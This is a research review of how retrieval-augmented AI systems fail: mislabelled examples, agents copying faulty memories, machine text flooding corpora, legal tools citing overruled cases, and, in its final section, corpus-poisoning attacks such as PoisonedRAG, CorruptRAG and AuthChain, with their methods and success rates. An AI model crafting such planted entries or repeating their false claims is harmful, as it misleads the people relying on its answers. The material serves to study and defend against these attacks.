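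Training, as well as size, affects how well a model follows reversed labels. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), teaching models to follow instructions weakened this ability, and further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it. Small models may just become confused. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, close to chance.

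The early result seems unsafe to rely on for retrieved examples. *Learn to Select* (2025) used semantic search to help choose its examples and found that correct labels could matter substantially. One possible reason is that examples close to a query often share a label, and uniform labels have a much stronger effect than mixed ones.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, measured that effect. Six small models saw eight labelled examples, then decided whether a short description fitted a dog or a cat. With a balanced mixture of labels, they got between 51% and 86% of the dog descriptions right. When all eight examples had the label "cat", none got more than 12% right. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, dropped from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. In one of the smaller models, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, but the later layers replaced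 it with the label from the examples.

These were base models of at most 8 billion parameters, without the training that turns a model into an assistant. The effect also appeared in assistant models when they received plain text, but the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points in one of them, so it is uncertain how much of the problem remains in large commercial systems. If it remains, a retriever that takes entries from a mislabelled part of a corpus, like the pharmacy messages above, would produce the kind of prompt that does the most damage.

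Checking the labels wouldn't solve everything, because a correct example can also lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the usefulness of example i in a set of examples D as

ΔR(D, i) = R(D without i) − R(D)

where R is the model's expected error rate. The value is negative when the example does harm, even if its label is right. They rewrote film-review examples so that "I can say" became "I can't say", and changed the labels to match. Every example was still correct, yet accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across the model families they tested, in some cases below what the models achieved with no examples. Their explanation is that a prompt full of negations leads the model to expect a reversal of sentiment where there is none.

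Wrong passages seem more dangerous than a few wrong labels, since the generator may have no other source for the fact it needs. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares answers based on clean passages with answers based on passages polluted by misinformation. On one dataset, GPT-5-mini's score dropped from 82.18 to 36.54 and GPT-4o-mini's from 87.36 to 34.83. These drops are close to a worst case, because the polluted condition leaves out the clean passages that might have contradicted the false ones.

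### Agents that imitate their own past work

An agent that stores its own work adds unverified entries to its corpus with every task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), using GPT-4o-mini for most of their experiments. Each entry recorded a past task and what the agent did.

EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It started with 100 entries and worked through 2,392 questions, retrieving four entries for each. AgentDriver plans the path of a car. It started with 180 entries, retrieved one at a time and handled 2,000 traffic situations. A path counted as a success if it stayed close enough to the correct one over a three-second period. The CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and picks the type of attack from a list. It started with 100 entries, retrieved three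 at a time and classified 1,200 cases.

In all three, the more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It makes a memory useful, because an agent can repeat a solution that worked. It also makes the agent more dependent on its past outputs as the memory grows, because close matches become easier to find.

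The study compared four policies for adding entries. One kept the initial memory fixed, and another added every completed task. The third, a coarse filter, kept work that a language model judged good enough. The fourth, a strict filter, compared the work with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

| Policy for adding entries | EHRAgent, accuracy | AgentDriver, success rate | CIC-IoT Agent, accuracy |
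|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Add everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Coarse filter | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Strict filter | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Adding every entry to memory gave worse results than keeping the memory fixed, although the difference was negligible for the CIC-IoT Agent. The strict filter gave the best result for every agent. The coarse filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but left AgentDriver performing worse than with a fixed memory, so whether a simple check helps or harms depends on the task.

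Xiong and colleagues attribute the decline to error propagation, in which the agent retrieves a flawed entry, repeats the flaw, and stores the result as a new entry that can mislead it again. To test this, they let AgentDriver retrieve the same situations as before but showed it the correct path for each one instead of the path it had stored. Performance improved at once. The gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or used the coarse filter, but gradually closed when it used the strict filter. This is good evidence that errors in the entries caused the decline, because the substitution changed only the paths.

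Other entries did harm because they resembled the new task but gave the agent little to follow, as shown by an output quite unlike the stored one. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. For example, code that answers how many hospital visits a patient had would be a poor guide to answering how long those visits lasted, even though the two questions share most of their words. Such an entry can be entirely correct, like the film reviews in Qiu and colleagues' experiment.

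To remove bad entries after the fact, they tried three deletion policies. Periodic deletion removes entries that the agent has rarely retrieved lately; EHRAgent dropped any that it hadn't used during the last 200 tasks. History-based deletion looks at how the agent performed on the tasks for which it retrieved an entry. Once the entry has enough retrievals behind it, the policy removes it if

(1/n) · Σ Φₘ ≤ β, summed over its n retrievals

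where Φₘ is the evaluator's score for the agent's work on task m and β is a threshold. The entry is therefore judged by its results, so the policy can catch a misleading entry that looks fine when read alone.

The paper's formula for combined deletion multiplies the two tests, which would delete only entries that fail both. That rule should have kept more entries than either test alone, but with the strict evaluator, EHRAgent finished with 248 entries under combined deletion, compared with 302 under periodic and 784 under history-based deletion. The experiments presumably deleted entries that failed either test.

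With the strict evaluator, history-based deletion raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65% and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%, while AgentDriver gained less than a point. Combined deletion lost most of the CIC-IoT Agent's gain and lowered AgentDriver's score by about a point, but it left memories less than a third as large. With the coarse evaluator, deletion mostly lowered performance. The CIC-IoT Agent fell from 60.67% to 53.08% under history-based deletion, because an inaccurate evaluator also causes good entries to be deleted.

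Xiong and colleagues report that selective addition and combined deletion together produce an average gain of 10 percentage points over storing everything. Averaging their published results over the three agents gives a gain of about 17 points with the strict evaluator and 4.5 with the coarse one. The strict evaluator had access to the correct answers, which the operator of a working agent usually lacks, so the 17-point figure is a better estimate of the value of near-perfect checking than of the gain to expect in practice.

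### Rules inferred from faulty experience

Many agents store a record of what they did along with general lessons they write for themselves, such as rules, summaries or reusable skills. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that an error in such a lesson can persist after the lesson is deleted.

Suppose a shopping agent stores the rule "buy the cheapest listing" and follows it for a week, recording each purchase. The operator then deletes the rule, but the records remain. When the agent next looks through its records for lessons, it finds a long run of cheap purchases and may well write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction, as distinct from propagation, in which the agent keeps retrieving the original faulty entry.

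Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores records of past tasks but not the guidance drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks, including whether each attempt succeeded. It can use these records directly or have the model write guidance from them in one of three forms: actions to imitate from successes, a broader plan based on successes, or warnings drawn from failures. After the task, the system discards any guidance and stores only the new record.

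To choose among these four modes, the system looks at up to ten earlier attempts at similar tasks and estimates the value of each mode as

value = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the attempts that used that mode

The reward rᵢ is the outcome of the attempt minus a small penalty for each extra model call. The weight wᵢ is higher for more similar and more recent tasks. A bonus for modes with few attempts stops the system from settling on one mode too early.

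Wang and colleagues tested three open-weight models on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the researchers then froze its memory and measured its success on separate tasks. Agents using Anti-Persistence succeeded 59.9% of the time on average. Storing only records gave 53.5%, storing only lessons 49.0%, and storing both 49.3%, so adding lessons to the records lowered the average.

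A narrower experiment kept Anti-Persistence's method of writing guidance and changed only whether the agent stored the guidance afterwards. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, gained 3.3 and 6.7 points.

This supports the remedy better than it supports the explanation. Stored lessons could do harm without leading to more bad lessons, for instance by taking up space in the prompt that a more relevant record would have filled. To test the explanation more directly, Wang and colleagues flagged lessons that were associated with lower success rates and traced which earlier lessons had been in use when the underlying records were made. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.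 But a lesson may also be flagged because the agent retrieves it for difficult tasks, and related lessons would tend to be retrieved for the same tasks. The researchers describe the finding as an association, not a causal effect.

Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson on WebShop, an agent that stored only lessons improved from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence cut its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The experiment doesn't show whether the screening missed errors or whether sound general advice was worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

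Xiong and colleagues found that storing every attempt was harmful. Anti-Persistence also stores every attempt, but it records the outcome, so the agent can treat a failure as a warning instead of an example. This probably explains the apparent disagreement between the two studies of agents. Both methods depend on knowing whether past work succeeded, which the test environments reported automatically. A customer-service agent may never find out whether its answer was right. Neither study shows what happens in that case or considers someone deliberately writing false experiences into the memory.

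### Machine-generated text in a shared corpus

The same loop can occur on the web, where one system's answers become another system's sources. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated it with 200 questions from each of four datasets. They began with a corpus of human-written text and added answers that language models had written without looking anything up. In each later round, the models answered the questions again using retrieved entries, and the new answers were added to the corpus.

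The first batch of machine-generated text mostly improved retrieval. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of questions for which keyword search found the correct answer in the top five entries rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Between the first round and the tenth, however, that share fell by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, two other question sets. By the end, human-written texts made up less than 10% of the top 50 entries.

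The accuracy of the final answers barely changed because retrieval had worsened on questions that the models were already getting wrong. By the tenth round, the top five entries almost always contained the correct answer when the model answered correctly, and almost never did when it answered wrongly. As in the earlier vote among copies, repeated wrong answers, this time written by the models themselves, had filled the top results and pushed out the texts that could have corrected them.

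Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, repeated the idea with newer models and real web pages. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages through Google, then added as many as 20 articles that GPT-5-nano had written by combining those pages. When machine-generated articles made up 67% of the pool, they took about 80% of the top ten places, whether keyword search or a language model did the ranking. Answer accuracy stayed between 67% and 71% throughout.

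The synthetic articles were correct more often than the originals (66.8% against 51.7%), but the system's sources became less independent. Twenty articles derived from the same ten pages contain at most ten pages' worth of evidence, and an error in one page can reappear in many articles. An operator who tracked only the accuracy of the answers would have seen nothing wrong in either simulation.

Both teams had the models write text specifically for the test questions, and Yu and colleagues also told their models to include keywords that would help the text rank. Ordinary machine-generated text is spread over far more topics, so these experiments probably exaggerate how quickly it would take over the results for a typical question. They are more informative about popular questions, which many websites have a commercial reason to write about.

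## Authority: precedents in courts and in rules for AI

Authority is an entry's standing to settle later cases. A court decision has authority when judges must follow it in similar cases, even if they think it was wrong. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes two forms of this duty. Lower courts follow the courts above them, and a court usually follows its own earlier decisions. A court can still overrule itself, as the US Supreme Court did in 2022 when it overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which had set the test for restrictions on abortion.

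Authority is different from relevance and truth. A Texas judgment about a dog bite may be relevant to a dog-bite claim in Ohio, but an Ohio judge doesn't have to follow it. A judgment of Ohio's supreme court binds that judge even if its reasoning is poor. A textbook isn't binding, even if it describes the law perfectly.

### A genuine decision that no longer governs

In *Arturo D.*, a California court allowed police to search a car without a warrant for identity documents that the driver had failed to produce. A later decision, *People v. Lopez*, overruled it. If someone now asks whether police may search a car for a missing driving licence, a system can accurately quote a genuine passage from *Arturo D.* that closely matches the question. Neither checking the quotation nor rereading the whole judgment would reveal that the rule no longer holds, because the judgment was written before *Lopez*.

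In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found a commercial research tool, Lexis+ AI, making this mistake. It presented the rule in *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *Lopez*, the decision that overruled it, in support. The tool had apparently found the right case but still gave the wrong rule. One possible reason is that a court has to describe a rule before rejecting it, so a passage cut from *Lopez* could read like a statement of current law.

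### What similarity leaves out

A legal retriever needs data on which court made a decision, where that court's decisions apply, when it ruled, and how later courts treated the ruling. Magesh and colleagues found several errors on these points in AI-Assisted Research, a tool on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw platform. One answer had Nebraska's Supreme Court reversing the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. Another gave a federal appeals panel's ruling that the full court had since overruled.

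Even a binding judgment contains passages with no authority, such as summaries of what each side argued. In a case about the virtual world Second Life, the same tool credited the court with recognising users' property rights, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds procedural posture, the stage a case had reached. For example, a ruling that a claim may go to trial doesn't establish that the claim is true.

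*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) argues that better embeddings will not solve these problems. A lawyer needs to know which rule was in force on a given date and which official act brought it into force, and a similarity score can't supply either.

Most of de Martim's examples come from Brazil's constitution. If someone asks whether it protected a right to housing in 1999, the answer is no, because an amendment added housing to Article 6 in 2000. The old and new versions of the article share most of their words, like the nearly identical statements that retrievers failed to tell apart in Wu and colleagues' test.

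Cutting a law into short passages causes another kind of failure, because a retriever may return a passage without the text needed to understand it. For example, one item in Article 150 names religious organisations and their charities, but the ban on taxing them is in the text above that item.

Sometimes the full, current text isn't enough either. The constitution's wording on the presumption of innocence hasn't changed since 1988, but in 2009, 2016 and 2019 the courts changed their position on whether a prison sentence could begin before the final judgment. A retriever that returns only the text omits the rulings that determine how courts apply it.

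To prevent these failures, de Martim proposes looking up the law in structured records, using a function

statesAt(r, T, c)

that returns the versions and interpretations of rule r that were valid on date T in legal context c, such as a particular jurisdiction. For Article 6 in 1999, it would return the text without housing. If no version was valid on the date, the system should report that instead of offering the closest match. It should also return any surrounding text that a passage depends on, and be able to list the official acts that created and changed the rule. A language model could still interpret the question and write the answer.

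The same lookup would exclude the rule in *Arturo D.* for any date after *Lopez*, if someone had recorded the overruling. Recording it isn't always simple, because courts sometimes abandon a precedent without announcing it. De Martim would have the system flag such cases for a person to interpret. The proposal is theoretical and mainly about legislation, and de Martim does not test it against an ordinary retriever.

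### Do citators solve the problem?

Legal publishers already hold much of the information that similarity scores lack. A citator is a database that records how later decisions have treated each case. LexisNexis has one called Shepard's, and Westlaw has KeyCite, which puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. A retriever could use these records, along with labels for court and date, to remove unsuitable entries before ranking the rest.

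This is a good answer to the claim that legal search needs an entirely new design, and de Martim's own proposal depends on similar records. But de Martim points out that a system can store such labels without using them when retrieving text or presenting an answer.

Checking that the cited case is still good law may not be enough. In a trial before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, and it answered with the overruled test from *Casey*. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, and had relied on that case's description of *Casey*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and it had a positive Shepard's symbol, so a filter that checked only its status would have let the answer through.

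Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statement first, then added citations and suppressed those with a red flag. If so, the filter removed the citation that would have exposed the error but didn't correct the statement. To prevent this, the filter would have to screen out flagged cases before the generator reads them. A red flag is also imprecise, since a case can lose its authority on one point and keep it on others.

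### Tests of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guidance written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. They preregistered the study, recording their questions before the main test. Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

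The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim, so an answer that cited a real case could still count as one. Another grader independently graded a sample of 48 answers, and the two sets of grades matched 85.4% of the time.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on about one in three. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, Westlaw's tool 42%, and Ask Practical Law AI about 20%. The remaining answers were incomplete, meaning the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate understates how unreliable it was, because 62% of its answers were incomplete and nearly half of the rest were hallucinations.

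GPT-4, which answered without searching a legal corpus, did worse than all three, so retrieval seems to have helped. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions about jurisdiction or changes in the law, but they were also frequent on general questions, so outdated authority explains only some of the errors. In several answers, Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

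These results are more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. Newer studies don't settle whether the same products have improved. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions about US law. The four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A Business Wire press release promoting Alexi gave Alexi's accuracy as 80% and the lawyers' as 71%.

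The comparison with lawyers is useful because an AI tool's error rate is easier to interpret beside the human rate, and Magesh and colleagues made no such comparison. But the Vals test left out all three tools from their study. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the AI systems also struggled with questions involving several jurisdictions. Those questions depend heavily on knowing which authority applies.

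*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a French-language civil code. Depending on the system and the corpus, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate, on the civil code.

The 8.3% figure needs caution because it was supposed to include both contradicted and unsupported claims, yet Das and colleagues report that 16.6% of answers from the same system and corpus contained a contradicted claim. The broader category can't have the lower rate if both measures used the same reference text. The study also provides little evidence about authority, since only three of its 317 questions concerned a particular jurisdiction or time.

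### Missing and fabricated decisions

A fabricated decision has no authority, and a search of a reliable case database can expose it. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief containing precedents invented by a chatbot. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support. Checking only whether the case exists would miss that error.

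Demir reports that the documented cases include judges' own orders. An error in an order could do more lasting damage to a corpus than one in a lawyer's brief, because a later search may return the order as a precedent. A check would confirm that the order is genuine, even if it relies on a case that does not exist. To fix the error, the court would have to correct or withdraw the order, and every database with a copy would have to record the change.

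Demir also tested what models do when the right authority is missing, using CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US judgments that cite an earlier case. Each passage has the earlier case's holding (what the court decided) removed, and a model chooses among five possible holdings. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case. This resembles a search whose top-k results are all near misses.

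Six generative models still picked a holding in 37.8% to 85.6% of the items where none was correct. Demir compared them with four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The decision models picked a holding in 30.1% to 60.8% of those items. The most cautious, Jev, also chose "none of these" in 26.2% of the items that did contain the correct holding, compared with fewer than 8% for every generative model. The generative models were mostly small and inexpensive, and those with adjustable reasoning used a low setting, so the strongest systems may do better.

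Checking a claim against the judgment it cites appears to be easier. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models full decisions from New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them. The models had to say whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The best reached an accuracy of 0.97, although plausible citations to precedents that the decision never mentioned caused the largest drop in performance. Neither this test nor Demir's asks whether a decision is still good law, so a model could get every answer right and still rely on *Arturo D.*

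### Using past decisions to guide AI

Developers often guide an AI system's judgments with written rules, but people can disagree about how a rule applies to a difficult case. Some researchers propose using stored decisions as precedents. Caputo argues that AI models are closely analogous to judges because both use past patterns to decide new cases. Caputo has since begun working with the researchers who made the two proposals described here.

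*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) turns this idea into three steps. Suppose a moderator has to decide whether to remove a comment inviting people to join a game's chat group. The system uses embeddings to retrieve similar comments and the decisions on them. A person or a language model then marks each retrieved comment as a precedent or not applicable. Finally, the system combines the decisions in the chosen precedents into a decision on the new comment.

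They tested the method on moderation decisions in three Reddit communities and on toxicity ratings by two groups of people. In the human version, 35 Reddit users and 60 paid participants saw 15 past cases for each new one. In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on written guidelines. When a language model chose the precedents, the gains in those groups were 20.8 to 32.9 points. Neither version produced a statistically significant gain in the fifth group, AmItheAsshole, a forum that tends to be lenient about what it allows.

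After reading the past cases, the participants also gave their own decisions, which did not have to follow those cases. In the four groups where the method had helped, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than those based on guidelines. This suggests that making the precedents binding mattered more than showing people examples. But in the fifth group, the participants' own decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than those based on guidelines, so binding precedents won't always be better.

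Accuracy here meant agreement with a community's earlier decisions or a group's ratings of the posts. That is a sensible measure of consistency, but it can't show whether the earlier decisions were fair. If a community habitually removed harmless comments, the method would score well by removing them too.

### Who can add or remove a case?

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for building a collection of precedents, using requests for legal advice as its example. The researchers began with 33 cases, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what legal strategy to follow. Twenty legal experts then discussed what should affect an AI system's response, such as whether the game's players include children. GPT-4 can use these factors to write variations of each case, and members of the public rate possible responses and edit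 the cases.

Many people can influence the repository. The researchers choose the first cases, the experts decide which differences matter, a language model writes new cases, and the public edits and judges them. Feng and colleagues also want to add new users' questions when the repository has no close precedent. They describe how to refine a case but give no procedure for removing or overruling one that is already in use.

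Chen and Zhang treat past judgments as "a reliable source of truth". Their method lets a decision-maker mark a bad precedent as not applicable, but only for the case at hand. The precedent stays in the corpus, and the retriever can return it for similar cases later. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that community norms change as new members join, so even decisions that were right when they were made can become outdated.

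A judge can add a precedent only by deciding a case that the court has power to hear, and only certain courts can overrule it. A case repository could copy part of this system by recording who made each decision, which community it applies to and whether a later decision has replaced it. The operator would still have to choose who can overrule a decision. Feng and colleagues designed their editing step to catch nonsensical details, and they do not discuss what would happen if a contributor deliberately wrote a plausible but misleading case.

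## Poisoned entries: errors placed to be retrieved

A contributor who deliberately added a misleading case to a repository like Feng and colleagues' would be poisoning its corpus. Unlike an honest error, the case would be written to be retrieved for the later decisions that the contributor hoped to change.

Poisoned training data is a different problem because it damages the model's weights. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* that a poisoned corpus leaves the retriever unchanged. The corpus is also easier to reach than the training data. Zou and colleagues note that many systems use models released by large technology companies, and an outsider would struggle to tamper with the training of those models, whereas anyone can edit a Wikipedia page.

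Entries with injected instructions are also poisoned, but they are easier to detect than entries that only contain false claims. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for both kinds. It flagged 95% of the entries with injected instructions but only 10% of those with false claims.

### Why a large corpus gives little protection

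Suppose an attacker wants the e-mail filter described earlier to let one scam message through. The filter takes a majority vote among the five closest stored messages, so the attacker needs three of the five to be labeled "legitimate". Three planted entries are enough, provided that no more than two honest entries resemble the scam more closely than the planted ones do. This is true whether the corpus holds a thousand other messages or a billion, because the filter counts only the closest five.

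Random errors are far less dangerous. If three false entries sat at random places in a corpus of N entries, the chance that all three would be among the five closest to a given message would be

5/N × 4/(N − 1) × 3/(N − 2)

For a corpus of a million entries, that is about 6 in 10¹⁷. The share of false entries in a corpus is therefore almost no guide to how much harm a few deliberately placed ones can do.

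Corpus size has some effect, because a bigger corpus is likely to hold more honest entries close to any given query, and the planted ones have to outrank them. But an attacker who knows the query can write something closer to it than honest authors usually do. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the question was at (0.6, 0.8) and the true entry scored 0.96. A planted entry with the same embedding as the question would score 1.00, the maximum for cosine similarity.

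In RAG, which involves no vote, a larger corpus still offered little protection. Zou and colleagues attacked two systems using the same questions, and the attack success rate was 97% with a corpus of 2,681,468 texts and 95% with one of 21,015,324.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Both figures come from PoisonedRAG, an attack in which the attacker chooses a set of questions and a false answer to each. For every question, the attacker adds a few entries to the corpus, with the aim of maximising

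(1/M) · Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ], summed over the M questions

Here Qᵢ is a question, Rᵢ the attacker's answer, D the clean corpus and G the set of planted entries. The bracket is 1 when the generator gives Rᵢ and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

An attacker can't easily maximise this directly without seeing the corpus and the generator. Zou and colleagues therefore derive two conditions that each planted entry P should meet:

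- **Retrieval condition:** P is in top-k(Q, D ∪ G), so the generator gets to read it.
- **Generation condition:** LLM(Q, P) = R, so the generator gives the attacker's answer when P is the only entry it reads.

A poisoned entry must be retrieved and must also supply the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A text that only resembles the question will rank high but offers no answer, while a persuasive false paragraph may use words that rank it below the unpoisoned entries. PoisonedRAG divides each poisoned entry into two parts, one for each condition.

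The attacker in this scenario has the list of target questions and a way to add entries to the corpus, but can't read the corpus or inspect or query the generator. In the "black-box" version, the attacker can't inspect or query the retriever either. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a publicly available retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

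In the main test, Google's PaLM 2 answered 100 factual questions from Natural Questions using the top five retrieved texts. Without an attack, it got 70% right. With five planted texts per question, about 0.0002% of the corpus, it gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Across eight generators and three sets of questions, black-box success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Access to the retriever's parameters did not consistently improve the attack, so keeping the retriever secret would have been a poor defence.

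Zou and colleagues also tested entries designed around only one of the conditions:

| What the planted entries offered | Natural Questions: share of top five planted | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: share of top five planted | HotpotQA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the question, no answer | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| A false answer, no help with retrieval | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
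| Both | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Planted texts that only resembled the question filled the top five results but almost never succeeded. On Natural Questions, texts that only gave the false answer succeeded less often than texts that did both, because honest texts outranked about half of them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the false texts reached the top five without added wording to match the question. They still had to be retrieved to work, but an ordinary false paragraph on the right subject was enough for that.

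Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but that description fits the retrieval condition better than the generation condition. A text that the retriever never returns can't affect the answer. For the generation condition, however, each entry is tested on its own, and an entry that passes can still fail when it is retrieved with unpoisoned texts that contradict it.

The main test hardly measured that kind of competition. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the generator received almost nothing else. The 97% figure therefore roughly measures how often a generator repeats a claim when all its sources support it. When the system retrieved 50 texts on HotpotQA, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate fell to 41%, which is still high for so small a share.

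The scoring was also slightly lenient, because it counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, even in a sentence rejecting it. When the researchers judged the outputs by reading them, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% on GPT-4, although it rose to 98% on PaLM 2.

An operator who watched only average accuracy would probably miss an attack like this. After planting the black-box texts, Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions the attack did not target. The retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. More elaborate systems that assess how useful the retrieved texts are before relying on them reduced the black-box attack's success rate only modestly, to between 73% and 87%, because the planted texts are relevant to the targeted questions. An agent that wrote its own search queries gave the attacker's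 answer 52% to 72% of the time, depending on the question set.

### From retrieved nonsense to a single persuasive entry

PoisonedRAG built on an attack by Zhong and colleagues that had solved only half of the problem, getting passages retrieved. Earlier researchers had shown how to make a passage rank higher for one query or a few. Zhong and colleagues wanted passages that a retriever would return for many questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. They adjusted the words of a passage until its embedding lay close to those of a large group of training questions, then tested it on new ones.

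A single passage of this kind reached Contriever's top 20 for 84.2% of unseen Natural Questions queries. Fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions queries reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a finance collection. Other retrievers were more resistant. Fifty passages had a success rate of 18.8% against one version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, and it took 500 to reach the top 20 for at least half of the test questions with every embedding-based retriever in the main comparison.

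Most of these passages were gibberish, so they gave a generator no answer to repeat. When Zou and colleagues tested the method as a comparison, its texts filled 99% of the top-five places but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also tried starting each passage with a conspiracy slogan. Ten such passages were retrieved for 59.6% of the questions, enough to put the slogan in front of people reading search results, but a slogan doesn't give a generator an answer to a specific question, such as who runs a company.

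PoisonedRAG added the missing answer but relied on planting several texts per question. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 Natural Questions queries in a system without poisoned entries and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts were relevant. Five planted texts therefore easily outnumber the relevant ones, but they take more effort to plant than one and are easier to notice. When the researchers limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, the retriever still returned it 99% of the time, but the attack succeeded only 52% to 69% of the time, depending on the generator. Nearly all of the failures came after retrieval, when the planted text appeared alongside four others.

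The CorruptRAG attack plants a single entry to discredit the competing texts instead of outnumbering them. The entry states that the correct answer is out of date or mistaken, and presents the false one as newer. The attack succeeded 85% to 97% of the time on Natural Questions, and the rate stayed similar when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five. A defence that expanded the correct knowledge available to the generator cut PoisonedRAG's success from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's two versions still succeeded about 80% of the time.

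*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a different method. It begins with a failed attack, in which a single false document replaced "Kosovo" with "Nagorno-Karabakh". The generator still answered "Kosovo" because several other documents named it and the model had learned the same answer in training. The paper's own attack, AuthChain, tries to overcome both obstacles with a document that covers every part of the question in one connected account, so that it looks more complete than honest documents that each cover only a part. The document also claims the backing of a suitable institution and gives a recent date. AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions, averaged over six generators.

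The claim about authority seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' finding that adding scientific references to a paragraph didn't make it more convincing. But AuthChain's authority text also matches the elements of the question, so part of its effect may come from relevance. Either way, the attacker can name an institution without its endorsement.

### Images with captions

In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that answer questions from captioned images. The retriever embeds questions and images in a shared space, then looks for the images closest to the question. An attacker who knows the retriever can slightly change an image's pixels to move its embedding towards the question while keeping the image plausible to look at.

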